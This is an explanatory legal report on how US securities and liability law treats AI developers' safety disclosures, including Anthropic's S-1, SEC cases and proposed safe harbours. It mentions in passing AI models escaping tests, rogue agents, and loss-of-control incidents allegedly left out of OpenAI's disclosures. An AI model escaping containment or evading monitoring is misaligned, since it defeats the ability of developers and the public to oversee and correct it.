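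The leading case is *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp.* (1968). BarChris, which built bowling alleys, sold bonds to the public in 1961 and went bankrupt the next year. Its registration statement had overstated its sales and orders and concealed trouble collecting money from customers. A federal judge in New York held that every defendant had failed to prove due diligence for at least part of the document. The underwriters' lawyer had asked managers sensible questions but accepted their answers without reading the contracts and minutes that would have contradicted them. A director who had joined about a month before the offering was also liable because he had relied on his colleagues' assurances.

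A bank that underwrites an AI company's shares cannot just repeat what managers say about the company's monitoring. It needs someone competent to look at the logs or test results. Directors and underwriters may rely more on parts of a registration statement that an expert has certified, such as audited accounts, if they have no reason to doubt them. A review by an outside evaluator such as METR would not count as expert-certified unless the evaluator had agreed to be named as an expert in the registration statement.

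Such a review can still be a warning that the banks have to follow up. For example, 13 days before Anthropic's registration statement took effect, METR published its criticism of how the company had described the acceleration of its research.

### Forecasts in a first offering

The 1995 statute contains a safe harbour for forecasts. It protects a company that labels a forecast as such and gives meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. It also protects a company if the investor cannot prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. But Congress excluded initial public offerings, in which a company first sells shares to the public. Such a company has no history of public reporting against which investors can judge its predictions. The exclusion matters for AI developers because many of their most important safety statements are predictions about models they have not built.

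Two protections remain. Even without the statute, courts can dismiss a claim over a forecast if specific warnings accompanied it. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a Section 11 case, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong.

An opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for it. The Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful but has never consulted a lawyer. An AI developer would have the same problem if it wrote "we believe our monitoring would detect a rogue agent" but had never tested the monitoring.

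### Which safety statements can investors sue over?

Courts have dealt with this question mostly after disasters. In April 2010 an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Massey had told investors that its rate of lost-time accidents was better than the industry average. Investors sued, alleging that the company had understated the rate. In 2012 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case and rejected the argument that Massey's safety statements were puffery. Massey's new owner later settled for $265 million, so no jury decided whether the statements were false.

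The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers in April 2010, and investors sued BP over its earlier statements about safety reforms. A federal judge in Houston dismissed many of the claims but kept some about specific facts. For example, BP had presented a new safety management system as covering its operations generally, but the investors alleged that it did not apply to rigs owned by contractors, such as the Deepwater Horizon.

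Investors lost in *Singh v. Cigna Corp.* (2019). Cigna, a health insurer, had told investors that it had policies and procedures for complying with Medicare rules, and its code of ethics stressed integrity. Regulators then found serious failings and barred it from enrolling new Medicare customers. The Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of the investors' suit because the statements were too general to rely on, particularly as Cigna had also described the rules as complicated and uncertain. The case concerned compliance, but the same reasoning applies to statements about physical safety.

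As in consumer cases, the judges looked for a factual claim that someone could have checked. An investor must also show that the claim was false when the company made it and that its subject was important enough to affect the shares' value. "We have established procedures for testing our models" is close to what Cigna wrote. "We test every model for sabotage before our staff use it" is much closer to BP's claim, because a single untested model would make the statement false.

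An investor who proves that a statement was false may still recover little. In *Ludlow v. BP* (2015), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to let investors who had bought shares before the Deepwater Horizon spill sue as a class for the whole fall in the share price, because some of them might have bought even if they had known the true risk.

This problem could be severe in AI cases. Suppose a developer tells investors that the chance of an accident that would halve its value is 0.5%, but its own estimate is 2%. At $83 a share, the accident would cost investors $41.50 a share, but the concealed 1.5 percentage points of risk were worth only about 62 cents a share. After an accident, investors would ask for $41.50 and the company would offer 62 cents. Investors are better off under Section 11, because the company has to prove which part of the loss had another cause.

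### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic filed its S-1 registration statement on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2, 10 and 17 November. It took effect on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026), so a court would judge the text as it stood that day. The earlier versions could still be useful evidence of what the company knew and when. The completed offering covered 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), or about $93.5 billion, the theoretical maximum for Section 11 damages if the shares became worthless. Buyers in Anthropic's concurrent private placement cannot sue under Section 11.

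#### Safety policy

Anthropic tells investors on the first page of its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that its legal structure is consistent with its "commitment" to AI safety and responsibility. A court that followed *Cigna* would probably find that statement too general to support a lawsuit. The company describes the structure itself more specifically. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board.

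These statements also protect Anthropic, because an investor who has read them can hardly complain that the company gave up some profit for safety.

The Responsible Scaling Policy is less firm than an investor might assume. Anthropic (2026) called it a "voluntary framework" in a February blog post. Its stricter recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found the same position in the original filing, where the company supported slowing the most advanced development only if the rest of the industry took part. An investor who expected Anthropic to slow down by itself would therefore have little basis for a lawsuit.

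#### The risks of the technology

Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) counted nine safety risk factors in Anthropic's original S-1, six of them about AI itself. They cover weapons development, cyberattacks, autonomous behaviour and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had played down the danger considerably, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most alignment problems as ordinary ones. He also pointed out that Anthropic tells investors that recursive self-improvement, one of the main dangers, is central to its business and that it expects to lose to its rivals without it.

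The company's staff have been blunter. The Center for AI Safety reported in September that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. According to a commentary by The State of AI, using its staff's language in the filing would have given every plaintiff's lawyer a document conceding that Anthropic's main product might be catastrophically dangerous, while milder language would mean that one of its own senior researchers was publicly contradicting the filing.

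Milder language is probably less risky for Anthropic than the commentary suggests. In *Omnicare*, the Supreme Court wrote that a company does not have to disclose a junior lawyer's doubts about an opinion that his senior colleagues approved. Hubinger is not junior, but his estimate was already public, so an investor would struggle to argue that Anthropic hid it.

Investors may also care more about smaller dangers than existential ones. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the financial firm Siebert, said in Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) that he was far less worried about AI ending humanity than about operational or security failures with financial consequences. Those failures would be more likely to lead to lawsuits.

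#### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

The most revealing part of the S-1 concerns a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic meets it if AI's contribution to research doubles the pace of progress, or is expected to. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares what Anthropic wrote about this threshold in successive documents, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the first amendment to the S-1.

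| Date in 2026 | Document | What Anthropic told readers |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report | Leading indicators pointed to acceleration by a factor of less than two |
| 26 October | Original S-1 | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had in the past failed to notice an acceleration until afterwards |
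| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | It did not consider that this model had met the threshold, but was uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models |

The changes on 2 November show why lawyers read risk factors so closely. A company can mislead investors by describing something as a possibility after it has happened. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let investors sue Google's parent company over a warning that privacy problems might arise. They alleged that the company had already found a serious one in its Google+ social network. Anthropic first warned that it might miss an acceleration, then admitted a week later that it had missed one before, which is a much safer disclosure for the company.

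Zinner argues that the system card and the second amendment can both be true, despite appearing contradictory, because the card covers one model and the amendment covers the company's expected progress. He found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so investors received a clearer statement on this point than people who followed only the company's safety publications. Still, it would be difficult to call the threshold hidden, since anyone can read an S-1.

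Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Under *Omnicare*, an investor might argue that she needed those facts to understand the opinion, but she would also have to explain how a warning of faster and possibly less controllable progress led her to overpay. She would have a better argument if Anthropic already knew that meeting the threshold would bring large costs or delays. In the amendment, Anthropic wrote only that it was still "evaluating the implications".

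#### The pause after the offering

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The registration statement had taken effect 12 days earlier. A pause matters to investors because the company has about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, according to Rijo, who took the total from the first amendment.

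The date of the decision would be critical in any lawsuit. If Anthropic's leaders had already decided on the pause by 18 November and the S-1 described delays only as a possibility, investors could make the argument that succeeded in *Alphabet*. If they decided later, the S-1 was not misleading on this point when it took effect, and the Section 11 claim would fail. Anthropic does not appear to have said publicly when it decided.

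The offering's website and roadshow video are not part of the registration statement. Buyers can sue over false statements in either under Section 12(a)(2), but the seller can defend itself by proving that it took reasonable care. Anthropic could therefore use records of safety testing to defend itself in a suit over a false statement in the video, but not in a suit over the same statement in its S-1.

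Anthropic is now a reporting company, so the safe harbour can cover its later forecasts, but not its statements about the present. If the company writes that it has paused releases, it must have done so.

### OpenAI and investor suits so far

OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft S-1 to the SEC in June 2026, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). In September, Sam Altman ruled out an offering that year, saying that safety and alignment concerns made it the wrong time, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (Revell, 2026). A confidential draft that never takes effect creates no Section 11 liability. Rule 10b-5 already applies when OpenAI sells shares privately, but because those shares have no public market price, investors would have to prove they actually relied on a statement.

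SpaceX, which has an AI division, raised $75 billion in a June offering, CBS News reported. Section 11 therefore applies to what the company told investors about AI safety.

No investor appears to have sued Anthropic or OpenAI over a safety claim. The closest cases involve other kinds of AI. In 2023 investors sued Tesla, alleging that it had exaggerated the safety of its driver-assistance software. A federal judge in California dismissed the complaint in 2024 but allowed the investors to amend it. The judge treated some of the statements as protected forecasts and found too little to suggest that Tesla had knowingly lied. Investors in Evolv, the scanner company that later settled with the FTC, sued in 2024 over its claims about detecting weapons.

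### What the SEC has penalised

The SEC does not have to prove that any investor relied on a false statement or lost money, and for some charges it needs to prove only negligence. Its AI cases have mostly concerned companies that exaggerated what their technology could do. It has also penalised false safety claims, but in older industries.

| Company | What it told the public | What the SEC alleged | Payment |
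|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, 2024 | It used AI and clients' data to choose investments | It had not developed that ability | $225,000 |
| Global Predictions, 2024 | It was the first regulated AI financial adviser | It could not support the claim | $175,000 |
| Presto Automation, 2025 | Its AI removed the need for people to take drive-through orders | Most orders needed human help | None |
| BP, 2012 | About 5,000 barrels of oil a day were leaking after the explosion | Its own data pointed to a much larger leak | $525 million |
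| Boeing, 2022 | The 737 MAX was as safe as any aircraft that had ever flown | An internal review had found a safety problem | $200 million |
| Vale, 2023 | Auditors had certified its mining dams as stable | It had obtained false certificates for a dam that later collapsed, killing 270 people | $55.9 million |

All six companies settled, so no court ruled on the SEC's allegations. The SEC has also charged individuals with fraud. In 2025 it charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with raising over $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases when workers abroad did most of them by hand.

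None of the AI cases concerned a claim that a model was safe, but the same law applies to exaggerating a model's abilities and exaggerating its safeguards. The Boeing and Vale cases are the best guides to what the SEC could do about a safety publication. Boeing made its claim in a press release after a fatal crash, much as an AI developer might publish an incident account. Vale made some of its claims in sustainability reports, which resemble voluntary risk reports. A publicly traded AI company could face similar charges if it told readers that its agents were securely contained after its engineers had found that they were not.

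## Does legal exposure discourage publication, and would legal protection help?

The threat of lawsuits gives AI developers a reason to publish less about safety, but there is little direct evidence that it has changed what they publish. Several legislatures have considered protecting companies that follow a recognised framework, pass an outside check or publish certain documents. The protections enacted so far are weak, and none shields a developer from an ordinary negligence claim.

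### Why a lawyer might advise silence

Florida and California both used OpenAI's own warnings and disclosures as evidence in their lawsuits against the company. A cautious lawyer could conclude that the states would have had less to quote if OpenAI had published less.

Ramakrishnan thinks the problem starts before publication. A company that investigates its product may create evidence that the product causes harm and that managers knew, which can lead to punitive damages. A selfish company might therefore avoid running a test or looking closely at a bad result. Since the 1990s, scholars have described the same incentives in lawsuits over toxic chemicals. Ramakrishnan expects these incentives to do more damage in AI, because society depends heavily on developers to discover the risks. Regulators can order the makers of many other dangerous products to run tests, whereas SB 53 only requires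 AI developers to describe theirs.

The incentive not to test may well be stronger than the incentive not to publish. Suppose a developer expects ten lawsuits over a fault, and a bad test result would add $2 million to the expected cost of each. If plaintiffs would obtain the result through discovery in seven of the ten anyway, publishing it adds $6 million, from the other three. Never running the test avoids the full $20 million, unless a jury decides that a reasonable developer would have run it.

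The same logic can affect how a company releases a model. If a developer keeps a model on its own servers, its logs may prove that a hacker used it in an attack. If the developer lets anyone download the model, the victims may never be able to show which model the hacker used, even though Ramakrishnan considers this kind of release riskier. He doubts strict liability would help, because it would make proof of causation even more expensive for the company.

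He also accepts that much of the pressure to stay quiet comes from the market. A company would want to hide an embarrassing result even if nobody could sue over it, so legal protection could remove only part of that pressure.

### Reasons to publish anyway

Not publishing has legal risks too. If rivals publish tests for a particular danger, a company that never tested for it will struggle to convince a jury that it was careful. If the company did test for it and hid the result, discovery may reveal both the result and the decision to hide it.

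The law now requires some publication, but full risk reports, detailed incident accounts and research posts remain mostly voluntary, so a company worried about legal exposure could still cut them. SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise little in their published frameworks, because the state can enforce those frameworks and the law's good-faith exception does not cover broken promises.

Publications can also help a company defend itself. In its answer to the *Raine* complaint, which Ramakrishnan quotes, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o had passed mental health testing, "as shown by the safety scorecard OpenAI publicly releases". Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer, when sued over dangerous model behaviour, argued that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers claimed instead that they had taken reasonable precautions, and they need records to prove that.

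Kierans and colleagues argue that strict documentation rules for aircraft software made liability more predictable without stifling innovation. Predictable liability is a good reason for a careful company to keep records, but a careless company's records would mostly help its opponents.

Medicine offers some evidence. In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) found that new claims fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient encounters. The hospitals became more open without attracting more claims, but claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, and a private conversation with an offer of money is very different from a public blog post.

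### What AI developers have done

Some developers have loosened their safety commitments, but it is only an inference that they did so because of liability. OpenAI and Anthropic both tied the limits of their commitments to what competitors do, and OpenAI published its version in April 2025, four months before the Raines sued. Most frameworks are worded vaguely, which might reflect legal advice or uncertainty about what future models will need.

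Anthropic's decision to put its SB 53 commitments in a separate document is better evidence of legal caution. But Anthropic kept publishing its voluntary policy, so the separation affected the legal force of its promises more than how much it told the public.

The reasons for redactions and omissions are no clearer. Anthropic's stated reason for redacting METR's November assessment concerned other developers, not lawsuits. California alleges that OpenAI left most of its loss-of-control incidents out of its public disclosures. If it did, lawyers might have advised this, or staff might have considered the incidents trivial.

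Och's advice to write realistic policies is the most direct evidence of what lawyers recommend. It would discourage some ambitious promises, but it is not advice to hide test results. Mowshowitz, by contrast, suspected that legal caution made OpenAI's system card longer.

No developer appears to have said publicly that it withheld a safety finding for fear of being sued. This proves little, because privilege keeps the legal advice confidential and plaintiffs would quote any such admission. California's lawsuit may provide a better test. If developers' incident accounts become much less detailed in 2027, after a state has used OpenAI's disclosures against the company, legal caution will be a more convincing explanation.

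### How other fields protect candour

Legislators and courts have faced this problem before, mainly in aviation and medicine. Their solutions usually protect information that people share in confidence.

#### Aviation

American pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers can report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes identifying details and publishes many of the reports in a database. The Federal Aviation Administration generally does not use the reports to punish people. It also waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days and has a clean record for the previous five years. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and it does not stop an injured passenger from suing.

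NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System works partly because NASA has no power to punish pilots. A similar system for AI could let an engineer report a model's near-escape from a test to someone other than a regulator. But it would mainly protect the engineer, and her employer could still be sued.

Federal courts have disagreed about whether pilots' reports to their airlines' own reporting programmes are privileged. A court in Florida recognised a limited privilege after an American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, but a court in Kentucky refused to recognise one after a Comair jet took off from the wrong runway in Lexington in 2006.

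#### Patient safety

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects US hospitals and doctors that send analyses of errors to a listed patient safety organisation. Patients' lawyers generally cannot obtain the analyses or use them in court. They can still obtain the medical records and question witnesses, because the act does not protect the underlying facts.

A hospital also cannot use the act to withhold everything it sends to such an organisation. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), the Supreme Court of Florida held that the act did not protect incident reports that state law required the hospital to keep. If Congress passed a similar law for AI and courts read it the same way, developers could not use it to withhold the frameworks and incident reports that SB 53 requires.

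#### Self-critical analysis

Companies have also asked judges to create a privilege for candid internal reviews. The idea comes from *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), in which a federal judge in Washington protected the minutes of a hospital's staff meetings about patient care. He reasoned that doctors would stop criticising one another if patients' lawyers could read what they said.

Many courts have rejected the privilege or kept it very narrow. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit ordered the disclosure of a ship's safety committee minutes to an injured seaman. It held that even if the privilege existed, it would not cover routine safety reviews from before an accident. The court reasoned that companies already have good reasons to carry out such reviews, including avoiding lawsuits. Under that reasoning, an AI developer could not use the privilege to withhold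 its pre-release tests.

The court also said the privilege would cover only documents that a company wrote in confidence and kept confidential, so a published system card could not qualify.

These protections therefore encourage people to share information privately more than to publish it. A confidential scheme might help AI developers learn from one another's accidents, but it could also lead a company to report its most useful findings privately and leave them out of its public reports.

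### Safe harbours written for AI

A safe harbour protects a company from some liability if the company meets stated conditions. The main AI examples differ greatly in the conditions they set and the claims they block.

| Law or bill | Condition | Protection | Exceptions and limits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 AI act | Follow a recognised risk framework, with other steps | A defence to claims under the act | Did not cover ordinary injury claims | Repealed before it took effect |
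| Texas's AI act | Discover the violation through testing, feedback or a qualifying internal review | No liability in the attorney general's case under the act | Does not cover claims under other laws | In force since January 2026 |
| California's SB 813, original bill | Certification by a private body that the state had approved | A defence to injury and property claims | Intentional misconduct | Legislators removed the defence |
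| California's SB 813, as enacted | A voluntary audit against an identified standard | A court may consider the audit | The audit does not decide the case | Signed in September 2026 |
| Federal RISE Act | Publish a model card and model specification, and explain known faults to professional users | Immunity for errors when professionals use the product for clients | Recklessness, fraud and wilful misconduct, among others | Not enacted |

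#### Colorado and Texas

Colorado's 2024 act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring. The state replaced it on 14 May 2026 with a narrower law on automated decisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law requires transparency and documentation and gives consumers certain rights. GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor, says the new law dropped the old act's protection for following a recognised framework.

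The replacement for Colorado's earlier AI act applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was suspended after xAI challenged the earlier act in April. Because the earlier act never took effect, nobody can say whether its safe harbour would have made companies more careful.

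Texas's act mainly prohibits developing or using AI with certain harmful aims, such as encouraging self-harm or unlawful discrimination. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and the penalty for a violation that cannot be fixed is $80,000 to $200,000. Summaries disagree about whether substantial compliance with the risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, is a defence by itself. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, treats it as one, but AlgeriaTech's *What TRAIGA Is and Who It Covers* describes it as a condition of the defence for companies that find their own violations.

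The wording of section 552.105(e) supports a reading closer to AlgeriaTech's. The section protects a company that discovers, in one of several ways, a violation, and it mentions the framework only in connection with an internal review. This gives companies a reason to look for problems, the incentive Ramakrishnan fears liability weakens, but they do not have to publish what they find.

#### California's SB 813

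SB 813 began in 2025 as a much stronger safe harbour. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), explains that the attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a model was certified when it injured someone, the defendant would have had a complete defence unless the misconduct was intentional. The bill's sponsor, the organisation Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

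The committee gave the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software, uses it anyway and kills a pedestrian. Under the law, the pedestrian's family could not have sued the company or the developer for negligence. The committee also warned that the law, which was meant to encourage safety checks, would give companies a reason not to study the dangers of a certified product, because ignorance would make intentional misconduct harder to prove.

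In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer had taken due care. A plaintiff could overcome it with contrary evidence. The presumption would have changed little in a negligence case, because the plaintiff already has to prove carelessness.

The final law is weaker still. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state to set up a system by January 2028 for approving expert auditors, but no developer has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, an audit done to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Courts already treat industry standards similarly. The law also does not clearly settle whether the auditor's written conclusions are hearsay.

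OpenAI supported SB 813 and a companion law that creates a register of AI auditors, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both and warned of conflicting standards.

#### The RISE Act

The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, is the only one of these proposals that directly rewards publication. A developer would have to publish a model card, which is similar to a system card, and the specification that shapes the model's behaviour. It would also have to tell professional users about known faults and suitable uses, and update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering an important new fault. It could redact trade secrets only if they were unrelated to safety.

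In return, the developer would be immune from civil claims over the product's errors when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used it to serve a client. The bill would not protect a company like OpenAI in a case like *Raine*, because Adam was using ChatGPT himself. It does not appear to have left committee, and it will lapse unless the current Congress passes it before ending in January 2027.

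### A developer that publishes accurately but acts carelessly

Suppose a company sells doctors an AI assistant and accurately reports in its model card that the assistant recommended a dangerous dose in 8% of test questions about children. An engineer proposes an automatic dose check that would cost $300,000 and prevent about $2 million in expected injuries. Managers reject it to avoid delaying the launch. A doctor follows a dangerous recommendation, a child is badly hurt, and the family sues the developer.

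Under ordinary negligence law, the family has a good case, since the precaution cost far less than the harm it would have prevented. The Texas and Colorado laws would not change that, because the Texas defence applies only to the attorney general's case under that state's act, and Colorado's old defence concerned discrimination.

The original SB 813 would have blocked the family's negligence claim if a private body had certified the assistant. A good certifier would have noticed the 8% figure and refused to certify it, so whether the family could sue for negligence would have depended on how well the certifier did its job. Under the amended bill, the family could have used the model card to overcome the presumption of care. Under the enacted law, the jury may hear about an audit but can still find the company careless.

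Under the RISE Act, the model card that earns the company immunity could also help the family overcome it. Because the company has met the publication condition, the family must prove something worse than negligence, such as recklessness. The model card proves that the company knew about the danger, and the engineer's rejected proposal shows that a cheap solution was available.

If managers had honestly but carelessly misjudged the value of the dose check, the company would probably keep its immunity. The family might still sue the doctor, who had access to the warning. That is reasonable if the doctor could see when to distrust the assistant, but a doctor cannot tell from an overall error rate of 8% which answers are dangerous. By contrast, a rival that added the dose check but updated its model card a week late could lose its immunity.

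### Would protection reward safety or paperwork?

Supporters of safe harbours want companies to know in advance what the law expects. Fathom points out that a juror may have to decide whether tests a developer ran ten years earlier, when the field was young, were reasonable. By then, other developers may learn little from the verdict about what to do next. Fathom wants experts to set standards of care and keep updating them. Kierans and colleagues cite the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps nuclear operators' liability, as a sign that limits on liability can lead companies to accept demanding safety standards.

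Dean Ball, a policy writer and Fathom fellow, suggested that following industry best practices should protect AI companies. In a discussion on his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, a reader described carmakers' frustration at meeting detailed safety standards and still being sued in the United States. Another commenter replied that companies can already present compliance as evidence of care, and asked why businesses with a financial interest should write rules that bind a jury.

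That objection is convincing while AI standards are so new. Industry groups themselves called the AI auditing system "virtually non-existent" in a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The Senate committee had also warned that certifiers competing for clients might lower their standards. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) uses the phrase "accountability theatre" to describe companies producing paperwork instead of making real safety improvements. Immunity would make that paperwork more valuable and leave injured people to bear their own losses when it fails to prevent harm.

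A narrower rule could protect the publication without excusing the conduct. Rule 407 already works similarly for repairs made after an injury. In the dosing case, such a rule might stop the family from using the model card to prove fault but let them prove the same 8% error rate from test logs. Plaintiffs would still need to be allowed to cite the card in their complaint, because they usually cannot obtain the logs until discovery.

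Ramakrishnan would make concealment more expensive instead. He suggests that legislatures consider extra damages when a developer wrongfully injures someone and neither disclosed the incident nor made reasonable efforts to discover and disclose it. Suppose a company would pay $10 million if it disclosed an incident, but has a 60% chance of paying if it conceals it. Concealment then costs $6 million on average, less than disclosure. Doubling the damages for concealment raises its expected cost to $12 million, so disclosure becomes cheaper. If the chance of being caught were below 50%, doubling would not be enough.

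He would also consider extra damages for developers that had not hired competent independent investigators, and personal liability for their directors and officers after a catastrophe. These penalties would come only after a successful lawsuit.

Illinois has chosen to require outside checks in advance. Governor JB Pritzker signed a law requiring large developers to disclose risks and undergo independent audits, according to NewsTalk 600 KCOL's *IL Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Law* (2026). According to the Assembly committee's analysis, auditors must report each year on whether the developer has complied and describe any material deviations. The state can read the full audit, and the company must publish a summary.

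In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that evaluators see unredacted risk reports and say publicly whether the redactions were appropriate. That would make it harder for a company to hide an embarrassing result by calling it a trade secret. It would help less if the company had chosen not to run a test, unless the evaluator could run it or publicly report that it was missing.
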